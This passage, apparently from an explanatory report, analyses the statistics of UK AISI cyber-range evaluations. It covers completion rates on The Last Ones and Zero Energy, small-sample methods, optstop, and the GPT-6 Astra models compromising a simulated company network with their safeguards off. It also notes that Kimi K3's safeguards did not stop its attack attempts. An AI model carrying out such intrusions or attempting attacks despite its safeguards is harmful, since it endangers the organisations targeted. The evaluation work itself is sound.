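A lag in months is also less precise than it looks. It depends on the release date of the closed model with the closest score, so a small change in a model's score can change the lag by several months. AISI also did little to adapt its setup to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

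The comparison would look different if each model had the same budget in dollars instead of tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts would be of little use on The Last Ones, where V4-Pro stopped early, but they could matter for shorter attacks that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

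In a joint assessment later that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the test in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models did so in 6 and 7 of 10.

The completion counts alone leave some doubt about whether Kimi K3 is worse than the other models. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 1 completion against 6, and 0.02 for 1 against 7. Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps in its unfinished attempts. If the average of 28.5 steps refers to the two models that finished 6 and 7 attempts, their unfinished attempts averaged 22 steps, while Kimi K3's averaged about 15. Kimi K3 was also far behind on ExploitBench.

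Kimi K3 averaged roughly as many steps as Opus 4.6, a model five months older that had averaged 16 steps in April. That would put its lag within the 4 to 7 months AISI had found for other open models. But with ten attempts per model, a difference of one step in either direction means very little.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, to measure the most they could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in steps therefore reflects a difference in ability, and it may be larger than the gap in what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

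### Getting more from small samples

Ten attempts at one range are fewer than some statistical methods require. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least 20 to 30 data points per group for conventional methods such as the t-test, which compares two averages. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a software package for analysing AI tests that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points. Fisher's test and the exact intervals remain valid for ten attempts, but they can detect only very large differences.

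The same paper recommends comparing models on the same items and reporting an interval for the difference. An unusually hard task tends to lower both models' scores, so comparing them task by task removes that source of noise. This works well for a set of CTF tasks. Attempts on a single range can't be paired, because one model's third attempt has no special connection with another's third attempt. An evaluator with a dozen ranges could pair the results by range.

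*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a simpler rule of declaring a difference between two models only if their intervals don't overlap. This guards against overconfident rankings, but it can miss real differences. If one model completes 3 of 10 attempts and another completes 9 of 10, their exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% and about 55% to nearly 100%. These overlap, although Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.02. When the intervals overlap, evaluators should still look at the interval for the difference between the two completion rates.

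A hierarchical model can extract more information from several tests by analysing them together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for layered data, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. The model estimates all the layers at once and uses each result to help estimate the others, which statisticians call partial pooling.

Suppose an AI model makes ten attempts at each of five ranges and finishes 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7 of them, or 40% overall. Analysing each range separately would give completion rates from 0% to 70%. Some of that spread is probably luck, so a hierarchical model moves each estimate towards the overall average. If this had the same effect as adding five attempts at the average rate to each range, the 0% would become 13% and the 70% would become 60%. How far the estimates move depends on the data. If results differed greatly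 between ranges but little between attempts at the same range, the hierarchical model would leave the estimates nearly unchanged.

AISI had only two ranges in May, which is too few to estimate well how much ranges differ, so the result of pooling would depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. Pooling is more useful for AISI's many short tasks. Pooling the two Mythos Preview checkpoints because they share a name would be inappropriate, since it would move their estimates closer together and partly hide the change the analyst wanted to measure.

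AISI's *HiBayES* describes three tests of its method on public benchmarks. In one, the method handled a model's results on benchmarks of very different sizes, where t-tests require discarding or padding data. In another, it gave similar differences between two models to those from t-tests, but with a fuller account of their uncertainty. In the third, it handled tasks that models either always or never solved, a pattern also common in METR's data.

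Luettgau and colleagues argue that this kind of analysis matters most near a safety threshold. Suppose a developer had promised extra precautions for any model that finishes a range more than half the time. The newer Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, but if every completion rate was equally likely beforehand, there is only a 73% probability that its true rate is above 50%. The developer would have to decide in advance how high that probability must be to trigger the precautions.

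Evaluators can also add attempts where they are most useful. AISI's program optstop repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough, instead of always running a fixed number of attempts. It tracks the range of plausible success rates for each task and for groups of tasks, using 97% intervals by default. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width or when more data no longer narrow it. Otherwise, it runs all the planned attempts.

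The difference between a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and one that never succeeds is important, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop delays stopping by treating the interval as five times wider than it is. The method also requires tasks in random order. If the easy ones came first, the program might stop before it reached the hard ones.

Pilditch tested optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Optstop would have avoided 57% to 97% of the attempts. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. The lowest success rate in these tests was about 5%, so they did not check the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately.

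These savings would not carry over to a single long range. In the tests, optstop stopped when the interval was 5 percentage points wide. For a model that finishes a range half the time, reaching that width would take about 1,900 attempts, or roughly $160,000 at $85 per attempt. A width of 30 points would take about 50 attempts. Evaluators would have to accept a much wider interval on a range, or use optstop mainly on short tasks and spend the savings on more range attempts.

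Whatever rule evaluators use, they should choose it before they see the results. An evaluator who runs attempts until the first completion will overestimate the completion rate. If a model's true rate is 20%, dividing one completion by the number of attempts would give 40% on average.

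## Scoring a test that has no planned route

A range without a planned route, such as AISI's Zero Energy, has no steps to count. Evaluators can report only whether each run reached the objective, how long it took, how many tokens it used and how much it cost.

### The range and its results

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. According to Help Net Security, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, protected internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login details. To succeed, it must submit one correct credential for an administrator account in the research section. AISI told the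 models this objective but gave them no hints, as Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* explains.

The Last Ones contains flaws that its designers planted by hand, so they knew that an agent could reach the end. Nobody knew this about Zero Energy. The NCSC's review found no complete route to the objective, according to a secondary summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. This makes Zero Energy more like a real network, whose owners don't plant flaws for intruders to find. But until one model succeeded, AISI could not tell whether the others had failed because they were too weak or because the network had no way through.

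Human working time is also harder to estimate without a planned route. An expert can judge how long a known series of steps would take, but has little basis for an estimate when nobody knows the steps.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved the range in every completed run, while an older one had never solved it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
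|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed, 1 lost | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the public version may be a different checkpoint.

### Five hours or fifteen

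Many headlines gave the time of the fastest run, including Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) and Engadget's. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) put it in a sub-headline. That run took roughly a third of the median time and cost about $50, less than a third of the median run's cost.

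In May, when the best models still failed many of their attempts, a headline could report how often they succeeded, as in Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, which may be why so many headlines reported its speed instead.

An attacker could not count on getting a five-hour success for $50, because he would not know in advance which run would be the fastest. He could start twelve runs at once and stop them all when the first succeeded. If all twelve spent money at the same rate, he would get his result in about five hours but pay about $600. With a single run, he should expect a time and cost closer to the median.

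Some reports also confused the median with the average. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours on average, and Curs de Guvernare called the $168 an average cost. The two can differ a lot when a few runs take much longer than the rest. Twelve runs costing $50, $90, $110, $130, $150, $160, $176, $200, $260, $350, $500 and $800 would have a median of $168 and an average of $248. These costs are invented, but they fit the published median and the cost of the fastest run. When every run succeeds, the cost per success equals the average cost, so it may not be $168.

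### Twelve successes and one lost run

A model that succeeds in all twelve runs may still fail in later ones. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from about 74% to 100%, and a model with a true success rate of 90% would succeed twelve times in a row 28% of the time. To raise the lower limit to 95%, AISI would need 72 straight successes, which would cost roughly $12,000 if each run cost the median amount.

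According to Mathur, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs, which makes its success rate slightly less certain. The result is 11 of 11 if that run is left out, with a lower limit of 72%, or 11 of 12 if it counts as a failure, with a lower limit of 62%. AISI leaves it out by referring to "every completed run", which is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with what the agent was doing.

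Leaving out interrupted runs can make a model look faster than it is. If a fault is equally likely in any hour, a run that needs 80 hours is about twice as likely to be interrupted as one that needs 40, so slow runs are left out more often. Survival analysts would keep an interrupted run in the data as "censored", recording that the agent had not succeeded by the time it was interrupted. We would learn almost nothing about the agent from a run interrupted after three hours, but 150 hours without success would suggest that it was struggling.

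The median for GPT-6 Astra is fairly safe from this problem. With 11 completed runs, the median is the sixth-fastest time. A twelfth run, however slow, would move it only halfway to the seventh-fastest.

The success counts are enough to distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from the newer models. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, three failures against GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would give a p-value of 0.002 on Fisher's exact test. But the counts don't show which of the two Astra models is better. The other Astra model's median run took 2.8 times as long and cost 2.6 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's. This is evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is more efficient, although both figures also depend on how OpenAI runs and prices its models. Comparing the number of tokens used would partly avoid this problem.

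Running times are misleading when models fail some runs. A model that succeeded in only 3 of 12 runs, all within six hours, would have a shorter median time to success than GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators can prevent this by plotting the share of all runs that have succeeded by each hour. Failed runs keep the line below 100%, and readers can see the success rate, the fastest time and the spread of times on one chart.

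### The unintended head start

AISI meant the models to take over machines on the outer part of the network before they could reach the protected services inside. A misconfigured router let them reach those services directly from the starting machine. The models still had no login details, but AISI acknowledged that they had begun from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already got inside.

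The result therefore supports a narrower claim than AISI had planned to test. It shows that the Astra models could turn access to internal systems into control of the research section, but not that they could have gained that access from the outside. Repeating the test could not show this either, because every run had the same advantage. If the models would have got through the missing stage only half the time, they would have succeeded in about 6 of the 12 runs instead of all 12. The published times and costs also leave out the work that stage would have required.

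The comparison between models is less affected. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it failed despite an easier test than AISI intended.

On a range with a planned route, designers can spot this kind of error when agents skip the early steps, and can withhold credit for those steps. On Zero Energy, the error is harder to tell from a legitimate discovery because every successful run exploited a weakness the designers had not planned. AISI counts the router error as a fault in the test and the other weaknesses as part of the network. This distinction is fair because the error changed the starting position AISI had specified. But real companies also misconfigure routers, and according to Diario TI, AISI's review had missed this mistake.

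### Other limits

AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions of the models, so Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that anyone using the public version could break into a real company. Like The Last Ones, the network had no security team. The objective was also narrow, because an agent succeeded as soon as it submitted the credential, whether or not it could then find valuable data or remain in the network.

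Help Net Security lists more ways the simulated network differed from a real organisation's. AISI turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Both probably made the test easier. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. The lack of old systems may have made the test harder, since such systems often give intruders an easy way in. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

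AISI describes the results as a minimum, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might improve them. That is reasonable under the test's conditions, but the results are not a minimum for success against a defended company, where a security team might stop the models. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That is an expert's judgement about how well those networks are protected, and the test did not measure what share of them a model could compromise.

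The result is also relevant to OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capabilities, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions. One concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many important real-world systems. The other is the ability to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A range with a planned route is a poor test of the second condition because its designers have already chosen a strategy that works.

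According to Anews, researchers said the Zero Energy findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models meet the threshold. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. This was the evidence that their strategies were new, which the success count alone could not show. The test used a single network and gave the models a head start, so it is limited evidence of what they could do against hardened targets in general.

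### When all the scores are zero or perfect

Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but its step count showed that it got about halfway. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Zero Energy includes no similar measure of partial progress.

A test scored only as success or failure may give little warning before a model solves it. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed run. Curs de Guvernare reports that progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them during the year. A partial score might have shown AISI whether Sol was already close to solving the test.

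Once models succeed every time, the range is saturated and can no longer measure improvement in their success rates. Evaluators can then replace the tasks with harder or newer ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of browser flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, so that version can still measure progress. But evaluators cannot tell from the scores how much of the drop came from harder flaws and how much from the model having seen material about the older ones in training.

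Another solution is to use many targets of different difficulty. Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model is near 100% at any level, so the test can still rank them, and stronger models could score higher. However, the difficulty ratings do not match the models' scores. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Progress through the levels is therefore not a reliable substitute for progress along a route.

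### Finding milestones afterwards

Evaluators could recover some of the missing detail by reading the transcripts of successful runs, listing the milestones the agent reached, and checking which of them the failed runs had also reached. On Zero Energy, these milestones might include control of a first machine, a working login, and access to the management section.

Successful runs may take different routes, which makes partial progress difficult to score. Suppose every successful run first obtains an ordinary login, but only half then go through the management section. If evaluators count only the milestones common to all successful runs, a failed run that took control of the management section gets no credit for it. Measuring progress along the nearest known route would give that run proper credit, but may give none to a run on a promising new route.

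Evaluators should finalise the list of milestones before using it to score another model, since otherwise they could choose milestones that favour one result. They also need at least one successful run to show that a milestone leads towards the objective. Counting captured machines, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't require a successful run, but an agent can capture many machines without getting closer to the objective.

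A stronger model could also help measure a weaker one's progress. If evaluators saved the network and the agent's notes at the end of a failed Sol run, GPT-6.2 Astra could continue from there. If Astra usually finished much sooner than it does from the beginning, Sol had probably made useful progress. Evaluators would need several runs from each saved position because Astra's times vary so much, from about 5 hours to a median of 15.

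### New starting positions and active defenders

In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would divide the attack into two broad stages without specifying how an agent must complete either. If a model succeeded in all 12 runs from the inside but only 3 of 12 from the outside, getting into the network would be its main obstacle.

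AISI could add starting positions further inside the network to learn more about weaker models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed if it began with control of the management section, which would show that it could complete the last part of the attack. As with the milestone method, an agent placed in a section might do better or worse than one that had reached it unaided.

A test that starts inside the network may be of little use for ranking the Astra models, since they already succeed from there. Stronger isolation or active defenders could make it harder. Defenders would also make running time more important. Haigh points out that these attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders respond in time. If a security team always cut off the intruder after 12 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would still succeed but its median run would fail.

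Adding defenders would make the test more realistic but harder to repeat. A human team may be more alert on some days than others, and will learn from earlier attacks. AI defenders are easier to reset, but a new version of them could lower the attackers' scores even if the attackers had not changed. Evaluators would need to use the same defenders for every model they compare, and report how often attacks succeeded, how often the defenders detected them, and how long the defenders took to stop them.
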